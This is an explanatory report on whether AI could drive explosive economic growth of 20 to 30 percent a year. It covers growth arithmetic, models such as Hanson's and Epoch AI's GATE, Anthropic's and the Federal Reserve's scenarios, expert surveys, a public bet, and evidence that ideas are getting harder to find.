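# Explosive economic growth from AI, and what asset prices say about it

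## What growth of 20 to 30 percent a year means, and who forecasts it

Explosive growth is a rise in economic output of about 20 to 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the rate of modern economies. Some AI researchers and economists think artificial intelligence could cause it within decades or sooner. Their argument depends on transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. Such AI could replace workers and also do the research that makes economies more productive. Many other economists, including some who expect AI to become extremely capable, doubt that growth will get anywhere near 20 percent.

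In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) assessed how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth seemed plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. The Economist brought the figure of 20 to 30 percent to general readers in July 2025.

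### Output and what goes into it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economists write it as Y. A restaurant meal counts towards GDP at its price, while the same meal cooked at home adds only the cost of the ingredients. Rising prices would increase the total even if the economy produced nothing extra, so economists subtract inflation when they measure growth.

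This output depends on capital, labour and productivity. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and software that firms use in production. Labour, L, is the work people do. Productivity, A, which economists call total factor productivity, is the output obtained from given amounts of capital and labour. A bakery that doubles its ovens and its bakers can bake twice as many loaves, but each baker still produces the same number. If it finds a better way to run the ovens, the same bakers can make more bread with the same equipment, so productivity rises.

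AI could affect capital (K), labour (L) and productivity (A). Chips and data centres are capital, so if they can do the work people do, K starts to substitute for L. If AI systems also make discoveries, A rises faster.

### The arithmetic of growth

Each year's growth compounds on the last, so an economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives approximately the same answer. The table uses the exact formula and shows how each rate would change output per person in the United States, now roughly $90,000 a year, over 15 years.

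| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Output per person after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | $121,000 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 | $187,000 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 | $732,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | $4.6 million |

It is easy to underestimate how much the rows differ, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling incomes in that time, which sounds like a bold prediction, takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays near 2 percent for the first few years, it has to be much faster in the later years to reach the same level.

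Economic growth has accelerated before. World output grew by perhaps 0.1 percent a year before 1700, a rate at which it takes about seven centuries to double. By the late nineteenth century the rate was near 2 percent, and in the twentieth it averaged about 3 percent. Davidson traces the acceleration back over 10,000 years and attributes it to a feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. But in the richest countries, growth in output per person has been roughly constant for the past 150 years. In the United States it has been about 1.9 percent a year, according to a Moneywise article on projections by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that period, but none changed the trend for long.

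The historical record gives some support to both sides. Growth has sped up over the last ten millennia, which is a reason to doubt that 3 percent is a ceiling. But over the last century and a half, a series of great inventions did not change the growth rate. Choosing between these two readings requires explaining why growth sped up, why it then steadied, and whether AI would change those causes.

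### The range of forecasts

The highest figures come mostly from current and former employees of AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of something like 10 to 15 percent in February 2026. In August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to build "economic doublings" into their picture of the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas, who collected these statements, take Douglas to mean a doubling every year, or 100 percent growth.

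Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because several demanding assumptions would all have to hold at once. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is still more than double the current American rate, and they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

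Formal estimates vary even more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and twelve are below 3 points.

The lowest forecast is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 added up the savings on tasks that AI could profitably take over and estimated that they would raise productivity by no more than 0.71 percent in total over a decade. Other economists who have used this task-based method with different inputs get somewhat larger gains. A group at the International Monetary Fund, for instance, expects about 1 percent over five years for Europe. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that, in the ten years after most businesses adopt AI, it would raise annual productivity growth in the United States by about 1.5 percentage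 points.

The two highest figures are outliers, and both depend on a model's assumptions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated in 2024 that growth would reach about 18 percent a year if machines could do all human work within 20 years. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI built in 2025, yields 30 percent a year for the world economy by 2035 under its default settings. It describes what an ideal planner would do, which would have included investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, most of a year's US output. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not predict that US growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years, and expects growth of that kind to take longer.

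Much of the 400-to-1 spread comes from people answering different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effect on productivity, over ten years, of AI not very different from what existed in 2024. Korinek and Suh assumed full automation and asked what would follow. Aschenbrenner wrote about what growth "could" be, and Amodei likewise gave a range for what AI could do. An economist could consistently accept both Acemoglu's estimate for the AI of 2024 and Korinek and Suh's results for full automation. The remaining dispute is over how soon full automation will come and whether output would really respond as modeled.

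### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 economists at Anthropic put several of these assumptions into a single model of the US economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from the share of tasks that AI can affect and multiply it by the share of cases in which people actually use it. For mid-2026 they put the first at 14 percent and the second at 10, so that AI touches about 1.4 percent of the work in the economy. They then set three paths to 2030. In the modest scenario the two shares are 20 and 20 percent, in the substantial one 30 and 40, and in the extreme one 50 and 60. The gain on each affected task also differs: about 35 percent in the modest case, 57 percent in the substantial case, and more than a doubling in the extreme case. The dollar figures below come from the company's companion page, Anthropic's *What will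 our economic future look like?*

| US economy in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | about $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

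Growth in 1999, the best year of the 1990s technology boom, was 4.7 percent, so even the substantial scenario would beat it. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. At 2.5 percent a year, the same increase would take until about 2040. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and their 15.4 is about 16.6 in ordinary percentages, which is still below the 20 to 30 percent that defines explosive growth here.

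In the extreme scenario, the share of work that involves AI would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, and AI would have to do nine tenths of that work without a human partner. Anthropic says this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, and that some of the economists who reviewed the draft thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Other reviewers argued that the model may understate how much AI could speed up technology. In the model, faster discovery raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme case. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because they left out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

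Nearly all of the 15 percent therefore comes from AI spreading through office work, and growth could slow once that spread is complete. Korinek and colleagues stop their calculation at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid advances in robots, so their figures cannot show whether such growth would last. They also assign no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions.

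Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark brought the top figure to a wider audience in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), he argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish but tied to continued advances in AI.

### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

The US Federal Reserve is also considering the possibility of faster growth. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, opened a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 by describing three paths that the bank's staff had begun to study. In the best one, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and growth stays above its long-run average with close to full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs.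 Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) notes that Warsh presented the paths as illustrations, not forecasts.

On the remaining path, AI attracts heavy investment and share prices rise sharply, but the returns fail to appear, shares fall, and the economy slows. Warsh did not put growth rates on any of the three paths, but Warsh's reason for thinking AI unusual was close to the one that believers in explosive growth give. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports Warsh's view that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth might then hold at a level "substantially higher than the long-run average". That average is around 2 or 3 percent, and nothing in the speech suggests growth of 20 percent.

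### What surveyed experts expect

Surveys can supply the probabilities that scenarios lack. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the 2.0 percent typical of official and private forecasts.

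The researchers also described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can compress years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave this a 14 percent chance of being the closest match to reality. If it happened, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' 80 percent range as 1 to 7 percent. The median AI expert forecast 5.3 percent by 2050, as Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports. Both medians are close to past US growth, which averaged about 4 percent during the boom after the Second World War.

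Some individual forecasts differ widely from the medians. One superforecaster in the survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32 percent a year for the two decades from 2030. Karger and colleagues separated two sources of disagreement and found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive. This goes against Cunningham, who had said the main disagreement was about the pace of AI progress. If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI will not by itself bring the forecasts together, because two people who see AI do the same work can still disagree about whether growth will be 3 percent or 30 percent.

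Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their answers do not reflect what AI systems have done since. A later result from the same institute, which EconoTimes reported in October 2026, suggests that opinion has not changed much. In every group, roughly four people in five thought that the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, although the question was about the world in general rather than growth rates.

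### A bet on 15 percent

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026 on whether AI will cause explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. Benjamin Moll, who wrote the essay with Imas, bet $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000, for a total of $240,000. The stakes and payments rise with consumer prices.

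The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak as the baseline excludes a rebound from a recession, when output can jump just by returning to its previous level. The parties also agreed to count only humans as population, in case official statisticians ever include AI systems. The bet is settled as soon as one quarter qualifies. If none has qualified when the government first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, the other side wins.

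The odds are four to one, so a person who risks $1 to win $4 on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent. If all five were betting purely for gain, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would put the chance above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho below it. This calculation assumes a dollar is equally useful in both outcomes, but a dollar would matter less to people in a country that had just become much richer, so the fast-growth side may need to be more confident than the odds alone suggest.

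The bet requires less than explosive growth, since a single year of 15 percent is enough, and Anthropic's extreme scenario would just reach that by 2030. But the deadline is near, so someone who expects growth of 30 percent in the 2040s could sensibly take Moll's side. Even so, a one-in-five chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 is far from the view of the surveyed economists, who thought 7 percent was close to the upper limit for 2050 even with rapid progress in AI.

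The five bettors have $300,000 at stake between them, while investors in bonds and shares have many trillions. The prices those investors pay depend partly on how rich they expect the world to become. The two questions to answer are whether growth of 20 to 30 percent a year is plausible, given how economies turn capital, labour and ideas into output, and whether interest rates and share prices reflect any expectation of it.

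## Output when machines can replace workers

Economists usually describe output with the formula Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, about one third in rich countries, and the rest goes to workers. The two exponents add to 1, so doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output. Doubling only the machines raises output by 26 percent, because the same number of people must run twice as many of them.

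An economy that only adds capital eventually stops growing. Suppose it invests 25 percent of its output, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. At first it invests more than it needs to replace worn-out machines, so capital accumulates. But each new machine adds less output than the last and costs just as much to replace. Once capital is worth five years of output, replacing worn-out machines uses up the whole 25 percent and growth ends. Output is then only 29 percent higher than at the start. In this model, lasting growth has to come from higher productivity or from more workers, whom firms cannot manufacture.

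### When machines do all the work

AI and robots that could do everything people do would remove this limit, because firms could then build labour as well as capital. K would include the machine workers along with the equipment they use, and twice as much K would produce twice as much output. The growth rate becomes

g = s·(Y/K) − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is a year's output per dollar of capital, and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. Growth no longer fades as capital accumulates.

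Growth need not be fast, though. If saving is 25 percent of output, output is one third of the capital stock, and depreciation is 5 percent a year, growth is 8.3 − 5 = 3.3 percent a year, close to the world's average in the twentieth century. With the same depreciation, growth of 30 percent a year is possible only if s·(Y/K), the saving rate times the ratio of output to capital, equals 35 percent. The table shows what that would require.

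| Saving rate | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $0.33 | 11.7% |
| 100% | $0.33 | 28.3% |
| 50% | $0.70 | 30% |
| 25% | $1.40 | 30% |

Even if people saved all their income, capital as productive as today's would not quite be productive enough for explosive growth. At an ordinary saving rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce about four times as much as it does now.

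### What a machine worker costs

Whether capital could become that productive depends mostly on the cost of a machine that does one person's work. Suppose a $50,000 machine can do the job of someone who earns $100,000 a year. Ignoring running costs, it pays for itself in six months, so investors would buy as many as they could get. The US has about 165 million workers, and a tenth of its annual output, about $3 trillion, would buy 60 million machines. If labour's share of income is two thirds, adding them would raise output by roughly 23 percent in one year.

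That pace could not last, because as machine workers multiply, each has less equipment and fewer buildings to work with, so it adds less output and earns less. Growth then settles at the rate in the formula above. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu used the size of the US workforce and capital stock to work out that rate. They found that yearly output per dollar of capital would be about 1,262 / c^0.7, where c is the cost in dollars of a machine that replaces one average worker. They ignored depreciation, but the table below subtracts 5 percent for it and assumes saving of 25 percent.

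| Cost of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 33% |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a machine worker at $15,000, which they took to be the price of enough computing to match a human brain, at a rough estimate of 10^15 operations a second. That looks too low even on their own assumptions. They priced a leading 2023 chip and three years of electricity at $60,000, and such a chip matches about 1.6 brains, so each machine worker would cost $37,500. The $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's work. At $37,500, growth would be about 15 percent. However, the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost of a machine worker would fall to $15,000 in little more than three years.

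Other uncertainties are larger. Another respectable estimate is that the brain does ten times as much computing, in which case Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is unlikely at 2023 prices. If AI can match people with less computing than the brain uses, the cost could be far below $15,000. That figure also covers only thinking. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and nobody knows how much mass production would lower that price.

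### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Economists have discussed machines that replace workers since David Ricardo in 1821, but for a long time few calculated how such machines would affect growth. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Robin Hanson announced a model in which growth "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) set out the full version.

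In the model, labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first these machines cost more than their work is worth, so nobody builds them. As computer prices fall, building a machine worker eventually becomes as profitable as buying an ordinary computer. From then on, the supply of labour depends on the price of computers rather than the birth rate.

Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Labour has an exponent of 0.25 in the production formula, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. In this model, the world economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months.

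The tenfold rise has two causes. First, labour's exponent of 0.25 now applies to machines that get about 30 percent cheaper every year, instead of a population that grew by 1.5 percent a year. That makes the direct push to growth about five times as strong. Second, investors can turn extra output into extra labour, so each push leads to about twice as much further growth as before. If people will still pay only humans for some services, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

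Hanson called these estimates conservative, because general technology improves no faster after the change and because the exponents add up to only 0.77, so scaling up every input together brings diminishing returns. But Hanson also assumed that machines never wear out and that firms can build them instantly, which exaggerates growth. The result also depends heavily on falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling once machines had taken over, the same formula would give growth of 4.3 percent, just as before. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that being able to make workers as fast as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth. That would raise growth from 3 percent to 6 or 12 percent, which is still below 30 percent.

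### Three drivers and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu identified the falling cost of machine workers as one of three possible causes of explosive growth. Another is increasing returns. Machine workers could also do research, and any number of firms can use the same discovery, so doubling the number of machines would more than double output, and growth would keep speeding up.

The remaining cause is rapid automation, which could produce a large one-time rise in output even if growth did not become permanently faster. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines take over 90 percent of tasks and output rises a hundredfold. Output would grow 26 percent a year if this took 20 years, but less than 10 percent a year if it took 50. They rely on this argument less than on the others, partly because it assumes an almost unlimited supply of machine labour for the tasks that machines can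 do.

They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can replace most human work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains would make lasting worldwide limits hard to keep |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could still rise about a hundredfold |
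| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | A delay of more than 40 years looks implausible |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors in GDP have been small |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | A larger AI workforce raises output anyway |
| People prefer human service | 1–10% | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
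| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

These ratings are judgments. Each looks low, but if the five objections in the upper band were independent and each had a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so is about two in three. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the combined chance to be lower because the objections tend to hold or fail together. For instance, if large amounts of machine intelligence turn out to be very useful, AI could help overcome several of them. They conclude that if AI able to do most human work arrives, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They consider estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low.

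### From computing power to output: the GATE model

Hanson treated cheaper computers as given, and Erdil and Besiroglu treated the cost of a machine worker as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates both from the money that the world spends on AI. The simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers, $450 trillion of ordinary capital, and spending of $200 billion a year on computing. It then repeats the same steps for each year:

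1. The model's ideal planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and better AI software.
2. The spending on hardware and research increases the supply of computing, which the model adjusts for improvements in software.
3. Some of the computing goes into training larger AI systems. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do.
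4. The rest of the computing runs AI workers. The hardest tasks need about a billion times as much computing per worker as the easiest.
5. People and AI workers, together with ordinary capital, produce the next year's output, and the planner divides it again.

In GATE, tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much automating the others raises output, but people whose work AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. Productivity in the rest of the economy stays constant, so all growth comes from more AI workers and more capital. As AI takes over the last tasks, the model approaches the simple case in which output is proportional to capital.

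Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, world growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do between 50 and 70 percent. This surprised them, because they had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for longer. They do not take the dates literally, and they call the default run's 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

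They also combined three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs cannot move to other tasks. With all three in place, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is 12 percent, about the fastest that East Asian economies managed in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30 percent around full automation.

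The timing depends mainly on how much computing full automation would need, and on how much less AI would need to start noticeably affecting the economy. Researchers have little evidence about either. Investment also matters a great deal. The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is 24 percent of world output, and Potlogea and Ho report that the share is still 15 percent if investors are uncertain and developers capture only part of the benefit. Actual spending on computing was about 0.2 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the difference, including fear of regulation and the unknown cost of robots, but cannot tell which matters most. GATE is therefore better evidence of what the economy could do if people invested on that scale than of what it will do.

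### How fast firms can build the machines

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, about 3 percent of the human workforce. Matching the whole workforce would take roughly five doublings of that hardware, or five years if it doubles every year and 30 if it doubles every six. How fast firms can build chips, robots and power plants is therefore the practical limit on this kind of growth.

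Chip factories are slow to build. *GATE* cites a review of 635 construction projects between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from breaking ground to first production. Epoch's researchers model such delays as a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Under the default settings, adding as much computing in a year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, compared with one and a half times for ordinary capital. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30 percent a year, so for the stock to grow by 30 percent a year, half of all new chips must replace old ones. The model does not include the supply of electricity, which its developers name as another possible limit.

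The number of robots has grown more slowly still. It most recently took six years to double worldwide, according to *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Rose Hadshar. But people built those robots, and only as many as factories could use alongside human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold through more productive workers (a factor of 2), better-run organisations (a factor of 3) and more people in manual jobs (a factor of 2). Robots would take over later. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, they estimate that fully automatic robot factories would need about a year to copy themselves. They expect this process to go more slowly than improvements in AI itself, because making a robot takes longer than improving software and because robot technology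 advances more slowly.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, similarly concluded that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industries could expand if labour were free.

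Both estimates describe an economy in which machines already do all the work, so they do not show how long the transition would take. Growth would also depend on how much output people reinvested. If the number of machines can double in a year when all output goes into making more of them, an economy that reinvests only a quarter of its output doubles every four years, growing 19 percent a year.

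Waiting for new factories would slow growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that investment delays make only a minor difference, but the equation they use can produce a larger one. If growth would be 30 percent a year without delays, an average wait of two years between saving the money and having a working machine reduces it to 21 percent. If growth would be 100 percent, the same wait halves it. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak, so 30 percent is only twice what a large economy has already achieved. But China was catching up and could copy factories and buy machinery that already existed abroad, while an economy of machine workers would have to make its own.

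Even without these delays, growth from building more machines levels off at a constant rate once machines do all the work. For the growth rate to keep rising, the machines have to become better or cheaper, which depends on research.

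## Growth when AI does the research

Economists call ideas "nonrival" because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one worker at a time can use a machine. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once.

Because a second factory can reuse the first one's design, a firm can double its output by doubling only its machines and workers. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. The economist Paul Romer made this argument in 1990 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. His argument implies that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, so more researchers can make everybody richer.

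### The idea production function

Economists describe the path from research to productivity with an idea production function:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of productivity, A. On the right, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever. If β is positive, the same researchers achieve smaller and smaller percentage gains.

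Steady growth then takes ever more research. The right side stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. So, in the long run,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage gain in productivity from 1 percent more cumulative research effort. If a country doubles its number of researchers once, growth speeds up only temporarily, but productivity is permanently higher.

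### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates β by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. Research effort in the United States rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, according to the 2017 working-paper version, while productivity growth stayed level or declined. Productivity growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

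The table shows their estimates, which assume that λ is 1. The figure for the whole economy is from the 2020 version (the working paper had 3.4), and the others are from the working paper. The last column, calculated from β, shows how much research it would take to keep progress at the same rate after productivity doubles.

| Field | β | Research needed after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |
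| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Companies listed on the stock market | 0.9 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |

Chips have the lowest β, even though doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so the number of researchers needed rose only modestly with each one. Cotton was the only case in which research became more productive, and just one of two measures showed this.

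These estimates depend on how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. They divided spending on research, software and other creative work by the earnings of highly educated men. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the result is not a count of researchers, because the money also pays for equipment and materials. It adds that many researchers do not frame the question this way. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that firms may also have shifted their research towards defending their market position. If so, β overstates how hard ideas are to find, and AI researchers working on real improvements would achieve more than the formula predicts.

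The value of λ has little effect on the estimated returns to research. If researchers duplicate so much work that λ is only 0.5, the same historical data imply a β half as large, and the returns stay at about 0.32.

With returns that low, growth in rich countries could slow sharply. Charles Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. The rest came from longer education, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can increase forever. Once they level off, a population growing by 1 percent a year would raise living standards by about 0.3 percent a year. If the population shrinks, productivity eventually stops rising. The world could still recruit many more researchers, since fewer than 10 million people do research today. But if AI could do research, the supply of researchers would no longer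 depend on population.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Population and ideas once reinforced each other. In a summary of the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrates this with a small, poor population that needs 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm, before it can double. The first doubling takes 3,000 years. The larger population has ideas faster, so the next doubling might take 1,000 years and the one after that 300.

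Some evidence comes from regions that had no contact with one another. The economist Michael Kremer ranked five of them by population in 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly. Unrelated rankings of five regions would match only once in 120 times, though five regions are few and the early population figures are rough. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, later fitted a mathematical model of accelerating growth to 12,000 years of data. The model predicts explosive growth within a couple of decades.

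But growth stopped accelerating. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, so new ideas made people richer without increasing the population. Growth in the number of researchers stopped accelerating too, and economic growth in the leading economies settled near its modern rate. Roodman's curve depends on a feedback loop that broke more than a century ago, so it is a useful forecast only if something restores that loop.

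Davidson argues that AI could create a feedback loop in which new ideas lead to better chips and software, and to more wealth to spend on computers. These would increase the number of AIs doing research, which would then produce more ideas. For this to work, AI would have to replace people in nearly all the work of discovering ideas and putting them to use, including running start-ups and improving factories.

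The historical case has weaknesses. Davidson says the data are poor enough that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500. Most economic papers on long-run growth explain the acceleration by a single change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift from farming to industry, which needs much less land. If this explanation is right, the past gives less reason to expect that AI would speed up growth again.

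Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, accepts that growth accelerated a great deal, because if incomes had grown at modern rates before 1870, people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to survive. But he rejects the argument that growth could rise tenfold to 30 percent because it once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent. The multiple depends on the starting rate, which nobody knows. If growth had started at 0.03 percent, the same reasoning would make 300 percent look possible. He prefers to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points and has never jumped by anything like 30.

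Davidson agreed that the multiple is sensitive and relied on it less as a result, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3 percent growth. This reply shows only that 30 percent growth should not be ruled out in advance. Davidson and Benjamin Jones came closer to agreeing on how long such growth could last. Jones found a decade of it more plausible than lasting growth at that rate, which would make people 250 billion times as rich after a century.

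In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. He combined a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one third that it would then cause explosive growth. He also saw at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years. The 30 percent estimate is now out of date because AI has advanced so much since 2021. The one-third estimate depends on economic models, and AI's progress is weaker evidence about whether those are right.

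### When automated research makes growth accelerate

Suppose AI does all the research and society spends a fixed share of its output on it, so that research effort rises in line with output. Producing goods still takes human workers, and their number stays the same. Whether growth speeds up depends on what happens after productivity rises by 1 percent:

1. Output rises by 1 percent, and people invest part of the gain in new capital, which raises output further. Once capital has caught up, output has risen by 1/(1−α) percent, where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, that is 1.5 percent.
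2. Research effort also rises by 1.5 percent, which increases the growth rate of productivity by λ times 1.5 percent.
3. Ideas are now harder to find, which reduces the growth rate by β percent.

Growth accelerates if the gain in the second step exceeds the loss in the third. The condition is

λ/((1−α)·β) > 1

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and α = 1/3, the left side is about 0.48. Extra output funds less than half of the extra research needed to keep growth steady, so with these values, automating research alone does not make growth accelerate.

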